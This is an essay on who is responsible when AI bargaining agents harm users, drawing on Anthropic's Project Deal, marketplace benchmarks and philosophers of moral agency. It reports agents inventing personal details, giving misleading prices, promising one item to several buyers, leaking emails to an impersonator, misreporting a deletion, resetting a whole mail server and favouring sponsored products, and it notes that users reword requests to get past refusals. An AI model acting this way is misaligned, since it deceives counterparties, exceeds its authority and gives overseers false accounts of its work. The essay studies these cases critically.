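Even Anthropic could not show that Haiku caused the whole $27 loss. The same agents can agree on different prices in two negotiations, and the average loss for a seller was only a tenth as large. Anthropic could estimate that average because it had assigned the models at random and had data on 782 sales across four markets, but no comparable method could establish the loss on one bicycle.

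In an open market, people cannot sell the same bicycle four times to compare the prices different agents would get. The buyer's and seller's firms each know which model their own agent uses, while the marketplace may see only the messages and the price. Unless they share their records, perhaps no one knows that a weak agent has met a strong one. This is Veluwenkamp's epistemic gap with a further difficulty, because the seller thinks she got a fair price and so has no reason to ask who is to blame.

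A single poor bargain is not a wrong, and nobody calls it a responsibility gap when someone with a mediocre broker sells too cheaply. Over many sales, though, a bad broker may get a bad reputation. Customers who are equally happy with strong and weak AI agents will give them similar ratings, so other customers cannot use those ratings to avoid the weak ones.

A firm that provides agents to thousands of people can test its agents against others and compare average prices, and so find out what its customers cannot. Anthropic's published results have given it a further reason to do this since April 2026. If the firm gives customers a cheap model without testing it, or tests it and hides a poor result, it has control and either knows or should know that many of them will lose a little. It is to blame for not telling them, even if nobody can work out how much any one customer lost. A warning would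 give customers some control, as Matthias's operating manual does, although Liang and Xu's results suggest that it would have to include more than which model is stronger.

Sellers may also be able to take advantage of a buyer without her noticing. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones on behalf of a person described in a few sentences, such as a consultant who flies often. A second model read the conversation and estimated the most this person would pay. Its estimates rose by about a dollar for every dollar the true limit rose. When the agent instead had a dollar budget and orders to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

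The agent shopping for the consultant revealed the limit without disobeying anyone, by asking the questions a consultant would ask. Alavi and Nozari tested whether a seller could learn the limit, not whether sellers charge more as a result. A seller that deliberately used the limit to charge more would have both control and knowledge, and the buyer might never find out.

### The second snowboard

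When the employees met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that the agent had guessed his tastes so well from a short interview, though he probably would not have bought the snowboard himself.

The buyer knew that he owned the snowboard but not that his agent was about to buy another. The agent apparently had no information about what he already owned. The buyer could have mentioned the snowboard in the interview, but few people would think to list their belongings, so it is hard to call him careless. The seller had no way of knowing that the buyer already had one, and no duty to ask.

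Anthropic had designed a process in which no one could connect the two facts, though a single message before the purchase would have been enough. It could easily have foreseen that some agents would buy things people did not want, even if it could not have foreseen this snowboard. That was a reasonable risk in a small experiment with volunteers and $100 each, and according to a footnote in the report, agents should not be deployed this way in the real world. A firm that sold the same service to the public, without confirmation or returns, would be much easier to blame.

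An agent can't avoid such mistakes just by bargaining better. In Anthropic's book experiment, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. It has also explored having users sign a mandate, a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. One employee, Mikaela, told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose nineteen ping-pong balls. A signed mandate would prove that she had authorised this strange-looking purchase. But a mandate to buy sports equipment would also have covered the second snowboard. It would show that the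 agent had stayed within its instructions, but not whether the firm should have let it buy without asking.

Reusens, Goethals and Martens note in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) that there is no global consensus on who is to blame when an agent makes a poor decision for its user. They want users to give informed consent and to understand how far they remain responsible. The snowboard's buyer agreed to the experiment, but that does not mean he agreed to go without a simple check in any future service.

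### The house move that never happened

One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent was interested. One of the agents apologised for a slow reply, saying "life got busy with moving into my new place", and mentioned a new chair. It had invented both the move and the chair. The outing still took place and the story did no harm, but an agent could invent details about the condition of a bicycle in the same way.

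To lie is to say something one believes to be false in order to deceive. None of the people involved lied, since the employee did not tell the story, ask for it or know about it, and nobody at Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online, where people often apologise for being busy. If so, the story came from a familiar pattern of text and not from a plan to deceive. Work on artificial moral agents by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders raises the further question of whether software could be to blame without having a mind.

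Another false story in Project Deal did have a human source. Rowan, the buyer of the broken bicycle, had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent told the seller its boots had holes from walking the trails so long, and it got $10 off the asking price. Rowan had asked for the act, so he would be responsible if it had deceived anyone, though it was probably too theatrical to do so.

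The employee whose agent invented the house move had no such control, but Anthropic did. It could have instructed the agents to present themselves as software and not to claim homes or busy lives, or checked their messages for claims that nothing in the interview supported. Anthropic also knew the general risk, since it was well known by 2025 that language models make things up. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) still describes agents as susceptible to confabulation, or presenting invented details as fact.

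Anthropic may have an excuse if a responsible party must have foreseen this particular kind of story. On Fischer's view, it is enough to have believed that some agent would say something false. A firm that ignored this risk in a real market could then be to blame for carelessness when a buyer relied on an invented claim. So someone can be at fault for a false statement even if nobody lied, though carelessness is a different wrong from lying, and a buyer who feels lied to may not be satisfied with it.

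In other cases, the falsehood helps the agent's side. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents bargained over groceries, with one side knowing the other's price limit. Another model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). All five models averaged close to 1 ("misleading but technically true"). In one exchange, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price.

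Miceli-Barone and colleagues say they use words such as "lying" as metaphors, without implying real intentions. When they trained a small model to make more money, it got better deals and became less honest. A developer that trains an agent this way chooses what to reward, as the designers of Matthias's elevator did. Now that this effect is known, the developer should check for it before letting the agent deal with customers.

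Telling an agent to be truthful does not guarantee that it will be. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace in which agents were told to list only what they owned and describe it honestly. It compared the agents' claims with records of each item's owner and condition. All five models tested still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Of 916 deals that the tested sellers agreed to, the marketplace recorded 141, or 15.4%, as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. Sales targets and deadlines increased the number of attempted double promises from 71 to 107.

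A principal who gave the ordinary instructions had done what one would expect of her. If she added tight deadlines, she would be a little more responsible, but she still had no control over how the marketplace worked. Wang and colleagues had copied real second-hand markets where people arrange sales by message, so accepting an offer did not reserve the item. Reserving each item as soon as its seller accepted an offer could prevent many of these false promises, whichever model the seller used.

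## Floridi and Sanders's proposal: software as a moral agent without a mind

The agent that invented a house move in Project Deal probably did not intend to deceive anyone. On one influential view, software like this can still be a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that something can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". Their argument starts with a method from computer science for choosing how to describe a system.

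### Levels of abstraction

Suppose three people are discussing a used car. A collector mentions the alarm and the single previous owner, a mechanic mentions the replacement engine, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. Each has chosen certain features to look at and ignored the rest. Floridi and Sanders call such a choice a level of abstraction, defined more exactly as a fixed set of observable variables, each with a range of possible values. They think many arguments about what counts as an agent stay unresolved because people never say which variables they are looking at.

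At a chosen level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

1. It is interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings act on each other.
2. It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus.
3. It is adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Their best example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random and plays that move. She removes the beads she picked if Menace loses the game, and adds more of the same colours if it draws or wins. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

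Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the beads change but the operator follows the same simple rules in every game, so at that level Menace again fails the third condition. Floridi and Sanders think the tournament level is the right one for most commercial software, because users can see what it does over time but not its code.

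### Good and evil as a threshold

On this proposal, an agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine two carers, H and W, in a hospital. Both respond to the patient, make decisions without prompting and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is software. Floridi and Sanders say that an observer who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

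To judge such an agent's behavior, people choose a tolerance *T* and a function *f* that turns the observable variables *x* into a single number. The agent is morally good if *f(x)* ≤ *T* at all times, and morally evil otherwise. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

People set the tolerance, so the ethical judgment is theirs. The function can also measure things that have little to do with ethics, such as a fault that most people would say makes a product bad but not evil. In one example, a program like Menace plays against customers in a computer game. The program counts as unethical if it takes too long to stop losing, because the game would then be too easy and might not sell.

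### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software. They argue that software can be accountable without being responsible, though people usually treat the two ideas as one. An agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it had the right intentions or other mental states.

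This unusual sense of "accountable" is closer to what an accident investigator means by the source of a fire than to what philosophers usually mean by answerability, because it does not imply that the software owes anyone an explanation.

One of Floridi and Sanders's examples is a search-and-rescue dog. When the dog saves a life, people rightly see it as the source of something good, although to the dog the search is a game. Another example is Oedipus, who tried to avoid killing his father but did so unknowingly. He was the source of the evil but not to blame for it. These examples show that people can trace good and evil to a source without praising or blaming it, but not that the source must be a moral agent. A flood can also be a source of harm, and Floridi and Sanders themselves compare repairing bad software to building higher river banks.

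Floridi and Sanders propose three sanctions for software that does evil, modelled on those for people. From mildest to most serious, these are monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and deleting it without a backup. They point out that antivirus programs already offer similar options when they find an infected file.

These are sensible safety measures, but a firm could take all of them without believing its software was a moral agent. With AI agents, it is also unclear what to sanction, because deleting the agent that invented the house move would leave the same language model running every other agent in the market.

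### A bargaining agent takes the test

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to sell second-hand bicycles. The agent's language model does not change, but the agent keeps notes about past sales, which its software gives the model before each negotiation.

A buyer who sees one conversation can tell that the agent is interactive, because it answers her offers. If it cuts its price overnight without hearing from her, it is also autonomous. She cannot tell whether it is adaptable. The shop's owner, who follows a whole season of sales, notices that the agent asks for less after several buyers have walked away, so for him it meets all three conditions. An engineer who can see the model and the notes finds that only the notes have changed. The notes are like Menace's beads, so for her the software is not adaptable and does not count as an agent.

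Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency a matter of taste, because people can compare levels and choose the one that best suits their purpose. But a buyer who wants to find out why an advertisement was false needs the engineer's level, which includes the model, the notes and the shop's instructions. At that level, the software no longer counts as an agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) also uses Floridi and Sanders's levels to argue against them, by bringing out differences between computers and human moral agents.

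If the owner's level is the right one, the bargaining agent is a moral agent, since a false advertisement can harm a buyer. Whether it is good or evil depends on the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, 15.4% of the agreed deals were bad but went through anyway. Those sellers would be good as a group if the tolerance were 20%, but evil if it were 5%. Counting bad deals also cannot separate the sellers' faults from those of the marketplace, which did not reserve items.

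The proposal is more useful for deciding which software to fix than whom to blame. Its critics think such software should not be called a moral agent at all.

### Johnson: software has no intentions of its own

In the tradition that Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, describes, behaviour is an action, and open to moral judgment, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
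2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving a hand.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson grants that computers meet the last four. A bargaining agent's internal calculations cause it to send a message, which can cost a buyer money. But computers lack the intending to act. Suppose John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. For Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

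She still holds that computers are not morally neutral. Designers build a program to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users put it to work for their own purposes, so it carries some of their intentions. This makes it a moral entity, but not a moral agent. When the program does something, the designer, the program and the user act together, and all three are open to moral evaluation.

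Johnson tests this on a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody meant to kill that child, but people designed the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers placed it in the field, so it would be wrong to treat the explosion like a natural event. She then considers a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods over time. Its designer and user may not know how it gets in, but she thinks this makes no difference, because they chose to take the risk of releasing a program they did not fully understand.

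Defenders of Floridi and Sanders can reply that the pair never said software had intentions. Johnson's first condition concerns who is responsible, and Floridi and Sanders agree that software is not, so this part of the disagreement is about the term "moral agent". Johnson also denies that one should judge a program at a level that leaves out the people who made and use it, and that disagreement is substantive. Defenders can answer that the narrower level is useful when, for example, a marketplace finds an agent posting false advertisements and needs to stop it before finding out who designed it.

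A bolder defender could question the first condition. Johnson admits that the freedom behind an intending to act is somewhat mysterious, and that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That is a reason to be unsure whether computers could be moral agents, but she concludes that they never can be. If responsibility requires only guidance control, as Fischer holds, it may not need this freedom either.

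Johnson's view is more convincing about blame, though, because it directs attention to the shop that released a bargaining agent without checking its claims. Floridi and Sanders offer their view for cases in which investigators cannot trace a program's behaviour to particular people because teams wrote it, bought parts of it from others and changed it over many years. Naming the program as the source gives investigators a place to start, but they still have to look for careless people.

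### Himma: no blame without consciousness

Kenneth Einar Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts with two capacities that philosophers generally require of a moral agent. The first is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which means at least that nothing else directly causes them. The second is the capacity to know right from wrong, which Himma divides into understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

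None of this refers to consciousness, but Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities depend on it. He also argues that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. A shop owner could send her bargaining agent an angry message, and it would no doubt apologise, but if the agent feels nothing, no one has received her rebuke.

The most detailed reply is Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), which argues that a moral agent need not have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience such as pain. But Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and memory.

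The argument covers the capacities that moral agency requires, beginning with action. Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which people often have without any feeling. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher may feel no longing when she wants a marker to write on the whiteboard. If some beliefs and desires involve no feeling, a being without feelings could have them too.

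Semler then turns to moral concepts. Having a concept roughly means being able to use it appropriately and accurately, and perhaps to combine it freely with others. For example, someone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" should also be able to think "cats are cute". These conditions are demanding, but they don't obviously require feelings.

The examples are persuasive about ordinary beliefs, and they weaken Himma's claim about knowing right from wrong. One might still object that they all involve conscious people. A teacher can want a marker without feeling anything at that moment, but it does not follow that something that has never felt anything can want one. Semler also needs the premise that desires are defined by what they do, which many philosophers accept and others reject.

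Himma's remark about shame is harder to answer because it concerns the purpose of blame. If blame is partly an attempt to make someone feel bad about what she has done, it would be wasted on a being without feelings, even if that being fully understood the charge.

### Véliz: no understanding without feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a stronger claim about understanding. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her *reason*, since it has never felt pain and does not understand her complaint. Similarly, a robot that carries someone's heavy shopping does so because it was instructed to, not because it wants to spare their aching arms.

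Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, or capable of pleasure and pain, because acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, and valuing things requires the ability to feel. On this view, software is not a moral agent because it has at most a list of priorities with numbers attached.

Véliz also rejects the split between accountability and responsibility. Floridi and Sanders say that one can identify a moral agent without evaluating it as responsible, but for Véliz, being a moral agent means being responsible for one's moral actions. She also objects that their condition of autonomy does not rule out a tornado, which moves without human help.

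Defenders can start from Véliz's concession that one can understand a kind of pain without having had it, as someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz replies that one must at least know what *some* pain is like. That is plausible for broken bones, but less so for many of the wrongs people do in markets. To see why a false advertisement wrongs a buyer, one has to understand that she relied on it, that she would not have paid $900 otherwise, and that she had no fair chance to find out. It is not obvious that understanding any of these facts requires a memory of pain. Véliz could answer that someone who had never felt anything might know all of them and still not see why they *matter*.

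Véliz also argues that software follows proxies for moral reasons rather than the reasons themselves. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then endless others. This is a good objection to hand-written rules. A language model is less vulnerable to it, because it has learned from a great many examples of how people apply such rules and can often work out the vaccination exception without being told. It may still fail in unfamiliar cases, but people can test whether it does.

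Véliz anticipates the objection that psychopaths can feel pain yet seem to lack moral understanding. She replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and that moral emotions such as guilt may also be needed. This is consistent, but it makes the role of pain less clear. If psychopaths lack moral understanding because they lack guilt or sympathy, then moral understanding may depend on caring about others, and the question becomes whether anything could care without feeling.

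Véliz's main worry is the practical one that if people treat software as a moral agent, those who designed and deployed it may escape blame and have less reason to be careful. Floridi and Sanders can answer that identifying the software as the source of a harm does not clear anyone else of blame. But a company defending a lawsuit might well prefer to focus on the software's conduct rather than its own.

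### Companies as moral agents

People blame companies for pollution and fraud, even though companies feel no pain or shame. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups are moral agents whose responsibility does not reduce to that of their members.

Voting shows how a group's judgment can come apart from its members'. Suppose a bicycle company will launch a refurbished model only if its three directors agree, by majority, that the frame is safe and that the advertising is accurate. They vote on each point separately:

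| | Is the frame safe? | Is the advertising accurate? | Should the company launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company launches the bicycle because the directors passed both points, although two of the three think it should not. If a frame then breaks, those two can say they were against the launch. List thinks holding the group itself responsible can sometimes avoid a responsibility gap when the members' own responsibility falls short of the harm. Here the directors could have taken a final vote, so they may still bear some of the blame.

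List (2021) extends the argument to AI and tentatively suggests that some AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible moral agents, as companies are. He would consider a stronger moral status for AI systems only if they became conscious, a possibility he regards as very hypothetical.

Given this comparison, Himma and Véliz must either deny that companies are moral agents or accept that something can be one without having feelings of its own. They could reply that a company is made up of people who do have feelings. Its directors and employees understand what the company has done, can be ashamed of it, and lose money when a court fines it. A bargaining agent has no such members. Semler acknowledges this reply and therefore does not rely on companies, arguing instead that something containing no consciousness at all can be a moral agent.

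The reply is good, but it suggests a different comparison. The shop and its bargaining agent together resemble a company more than the agent alone does. The shop includes people who can understand a complaint, and it has money to pay for a mistake. A defender who relies on the comparison with companies may therefore end up close to Johnson's view that designer, program and user act together.

### Whether a language model chooses

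Most of these arguments are older than today's language models, which can discuss the ethics of a false advertisement at length. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this ability does not make them moral agents. His argument has two parts, one about meaning and commitment and the other about how a model produces text.

Keshet holds that only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must regard its actions as its own. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is merely faulty, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. A model may write that one ought to keep promises, and later defend breaking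 one, without treating either statement as binding.

The other part of Keshet's argument is about sampling. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it picks one. Suppose a bicycle's frame has been damaged, and when a buyer asks whether it has, the model gives "No" a probability of 70% and "Yes" 30%. If the software draws at random, about seven in ten buyers who ask will get a false answer. Users of the model can make the draw less random, limit it to the few most likely fragments, or have the software always take the top one. Keshet argues that none of this is choosing, because the system does not weigh the alternatives or commit to one. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce that reasoning in the same way.

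He is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the draw is the least important part of the process. If the software always takes the most likely fragment, the answer is still "No", without any randomness. Anything like a choice would be found in the reasons "No" had a probability of 70%. If adding the sentence "The buyer will rely on this answer" to the model's instructions cut that probability to 2%, the model would have responded to a morally relevant fact, at least in its behaviour.

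Keshet would call that a statistical correlation, not a response to a reason. Floridi and Sanders's levels are useful here. A complete cell-by-cell description of a broker's brain would not mention choices either, but nobody concludes that brokers never choose. Likewise, describing a model as a series of probabilities does not by itself show that it makes no choices at a higher level. To show that, Keshet needs his claims about meaning and commitment.

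Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict text written by people, and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning on answers the model generated itself. The small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to make more money shows how a reward can change a model's behaviour. Such training gives a model something more like a goal than Keshet allows. It does not follow that the goal is the model's own, because the developer chose the reward.

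The best recent case for the other side builds on Semler, who does not claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts. A defender can argue that if consciousness is unnecessary, then whether a model is a moral agent depends on what it can do. Researchers would have to test whether it uses moral concepts consistently and whether moral reasons change its behaviour intelligibly. Some models might pass to a degree, as older children do.

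The evidence from markets is not encouraging. Agents in Wang and colleagues' marketplace made double promises, which looks like the lack of commitment that Keshet describes. But human sellers under pressure also make double promises, and people blame them for it because they are moral agents. The two would differ in what happens afterwards. A person can recognise that she broke a promise and treat that as a reason to behave differently next month. An AI agent can do something similar only if the firm that runs it stores the promise and gives it back to the model.

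Keshet's argument about commitment is therefore more convincing than the one about sampling, at least for agents with little memory. Semler shows that a moral agent without consciousness may be possible, but not that anyone has built one. If firms give agents lasting memories and let them manage their own promises over months, Keshet will have to rely on the claim that nothing means anything to a model, which is much harder to test.

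In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks whether they imitate moral agents reliably enough to use. His ten criteria include sensitivity to context, resistance to manipulation and openness to correction. A shop could apply them to a bargaining agent without settling what the agent is. Like Floridi and Sanders's threshold, the criteria concern behaviour. Brophy uses the term "artificial moral agents" for systems that only simulate moral agency.

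### Who would be to blame

Suppose again that an AI agent writes "frame in perfect condition" about a bicycle with a welded crack. If Johnson, Himma, Véliz or Keshet is right, only people and firms can be to blame. The seller is to blame if she told the agent to hide the weld, and the firm if it skipped an easy check. Nobody is to blame if everyone took proper care.

If Floridi and Sanders are right, the answer is the same, because they do not hold software responsible either. They add that the agent is the source of the evil and that someone should repair, disconnect or delete it. Since the agent will not do this to itself, the duty falls on a person or a firm, and whoever neglects it may be to blame for the next false advertisement.

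The result changes only if some language models really are responsible, as a defender who went further than Semler might claim. The agent could then deserve blame for the advertisement even when every human had been careful, and Matthias's gap would close. The buyer would still gain little, because the agent has no money of its own. Whether the law could give it any depends on legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, duties and property. The agent's guilt also would not clear anyone else, just as a lying broker's guilt does not clear a firm that ignored complaints about him.

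List proposes a rule that does not depend on settling the matter. According to Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. Da Silva challenges this condition. For trade, the second option is more practical, since a firm can already sign an agreement to cover losses, but nobody yet knows how to certify that an agent is moral.

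All of these tests concern the software's own capacities, with little regard for whose interests it serves. A bargaining agent sells bicycles that belong to the shop. Johnson later developed this point with the philosopher Thomas Powers by comparing software to a human broker.

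## Johnson and Powers's proposal: software as a surrogate, like a broker

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that software cannot be a moral agent because it has no intentions of its own. Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, propose another way of judging it, by comparing computer systems to brokers, lawyers and performers' managers. They call these people surrogate agents because they act in a role and for a client's interests, not their own.

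Philosophers usually picture a moral agent as someone with a first-person point of view who pursues her own desires within the limits morality sets. A broker selling a client's bicycle does not fit this picture well, because he has no desire of his own to sell it. His personal interest is in doing the job. Other people can judge his work by asking whether he followed his instructions, took enough care and acted in the client's interest. They can ask the same questions about a program without knowing whether it has a point of view.

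The morality that governs such jobs is called role morality. As the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2006) explains, some roles make it right to disregard considerations that would otherwise be important, and to give great weight to others. For example, a broker may hold out for a high price from a buyer who is short of money, although a friend of the buyer might not. But a role does not excuse everything. Ethics Unwrapped's *Canceling Lawyers and Role Morality* warns about lawyers who use their role to justify breaking the law or their profession's rules, such as by filing frivolous lawsuits. Likewise, a broker who lies about a weld can't excuse the lie by saying he was only serving the seller.

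Johnson and Powers say their comparison reveals "the moral agency of computers". This departs less from Johnson's earlier view than it seems to, because they treat it as a further question whether the program, its designers or both should be accountable when something goes wrong. According to Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Johnson's later work with Merel Noorman uses surrogacy only as an analogy. A trading program can do a stockbroker's job, and a traffic light can do a traffic officer's, but that does not make either morally interchangeable with the person.

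### What a broker can answer for

A surrogate has authority to do what the client has allowed, which is usually more than she spelled out. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a client who tells her agent to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. A private courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the postal service has been unreliable lately, the agent may choose the courier, because he has implied authority to do what he reasonably understands the task to require. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

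Software has to fill the same kind of gap in its instructions. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A client could ask a human shopper to explain that purchase and refund some of the money. The bot has no money, so the user bears the loss unless a firm covers it. A payment mandate with a price limit might have prevented the purchase, but only if someone had thought to set the limit.

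A surrogate also needs accurate information. Johnson and Powers point out that human surrogates often have a duty to gather it and keep it up to date, whereas a program's information depends on its design and on what the user supplies. A personal shopper might have asked the snowboard buyer in Project Deal whether he already owned one.

Clients expect surrogates to keep some of that information private. Johnson and Powers wondered whether a program could "know" when to reveal it, perhaps to a government or a marketing firm. There is now some evidence that agents often can't. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues cite a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. A human assistant who did this would probably lose their job, whereas the owner of a software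 agent has to find out why the request worked and make a fix that may not stop the next one.

A surrogate has discretion within his authority, and the law compares his choices with those of a reasonable person in the same role. Cheong and colleagues explain that this standard comes from licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers who put a price on mistakes. AI agents have no comparable profession to set a standard for them. Benchmarks rank models but don't establish how good an agent must be before a firm may let it handle customers' money.

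The lack of a standard matters less for extreme mistakes. When one agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, the error was obvious without a professional code. It is much harder to say whether a bargaining agent that accepts $38 for a bicycle, when another might have got $65, has fallen below an acceptable level of skill. Johnson and Powers suggested that people develop standards of diligence and authority for such programs, perhaps before putting them into operation, but firms have mostly put the programs into operation first.

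A surrogate owes the client loyalty, so he may not enrich himself at the client's expense. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a client sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. He may not bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference. Software can't keep the money for itself, so it can look more loyal than any human, but the firm that runs it can design it to enrich the firm at the client's expense.

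A surrogate owes candour first to its client, who is entitled to the facts she would want to know. Cheong and colleagues doubt that an AI agent can reliably provide them, since a model's account of its own reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had only removed them from a memory file, and they were still in the text of the current session. If a broker made a false report like this, his client could question him, and punish him if he had lied. The agent probably hadn't lied, and questioning it would only have produced more text. A firm that wants its users to know what happened must keep logs that don't depend on the agent's own reports.

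Riedl and Desai note that a counterparty should also know whether there is a principal and who it is, so that she can decide whether to do business and whom to hold liable in a dispute. They think computer scientists have neglected this because the field's standard model includes only the user and the program. Disclosure should be one of the easier duties to meet, because a firm can have ordinary software attach the principal's name to every offer, whatever the language model writes, whereas a human broker might forget to mention it.

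Finally, a broker can refuse if a seller tells him to hide a weld, and he can resign if she insists. Cheong and colleagues explain that a surrogate in American law has no duty to follow unlawful instructions and is himself liable if he does. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and Riedl and Desai expect this to make agents resist harmful plans as well. But a determined user can find a model without that training or get around the safeguards. An AI agent also can't really resign. When a broker resigns, he gives up his fee and the seller has to find someone else, but when an agent refuses, she can reword her request and try it again.

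So a broker's duties apply fairly well to AI agents, but the agents lack a person's reasons for keeping them. A dishonest broker may lose a lawsuit, his licence and the respect of his friends. Nobody can usefully sue an AI agent or strike it off a register, and there is no good evidence that it can feel ashamed. A shopping agent can lose its reputation, as any product can, but the firm loses the business when customers leave.

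Cheong and colleagues conclude that a standard for assessing a human agent's judgment becomes, for software, a design specification that somebody must write in advance. A broker may choose to break a clear rule, but when an AI agent breaks one, the people to question about the failure are those who wrote, tested and relied on the specification.

### Whose agent it is

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, warns that the word "agent" may lead people to assume the software owes them loyalty, as a lawyer would. If a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300, the agent may be very helpful, but it works for the airline, and the traveller is the counterparty.

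The answer is different for LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch first novels to publishers. There the author does have a legal agent, which is the agency rather than the software. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers this the only plausible arrangement and says the agency would take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. It also warns that firms often use their terms of service to cap their liability or send disputes to arbitration. An author might therefore trust LitAI as she would a human representative and later find she has little more protection than someone who downloaded an app.

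Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, discuss "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose aims may have a hidden influence on an agent that supposedly serves its user. In Riedl and Desai's example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user may well be pleased to have paid less than her limit, but she doesn't know that she could have paid $25 less.

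This is a real possibility. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Stocker and Lehr expect new kinds of influence when software replaces people as visitors to online shops, because companies may then move their advertising budgets from websites to AI developers.

A secret commission leaves no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, because the company controlled the deal it arranged and knew what the deal was for. A human broker who took such a commission would breach his duty and might have to give up the profit. The commission is hard to detect because the user never sees the $425 offer. A firm could solve this by showing her every offer the agent found and every payment the firm receives from sellers, and she has good reason to distrust a firm that chooses not to.

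Divided loyalty is not always bad, however. Cheong and colleagues think complete loyalty could be dangerous, because an agent that obeyed only its user would help her defraud a buyer. Human brokers have never owed their clients complete loyalty either. A firm may limit what its agent does for a user in order to protect other people, but not in order to earn a commission.

### A bet on behalf of 10,000 people

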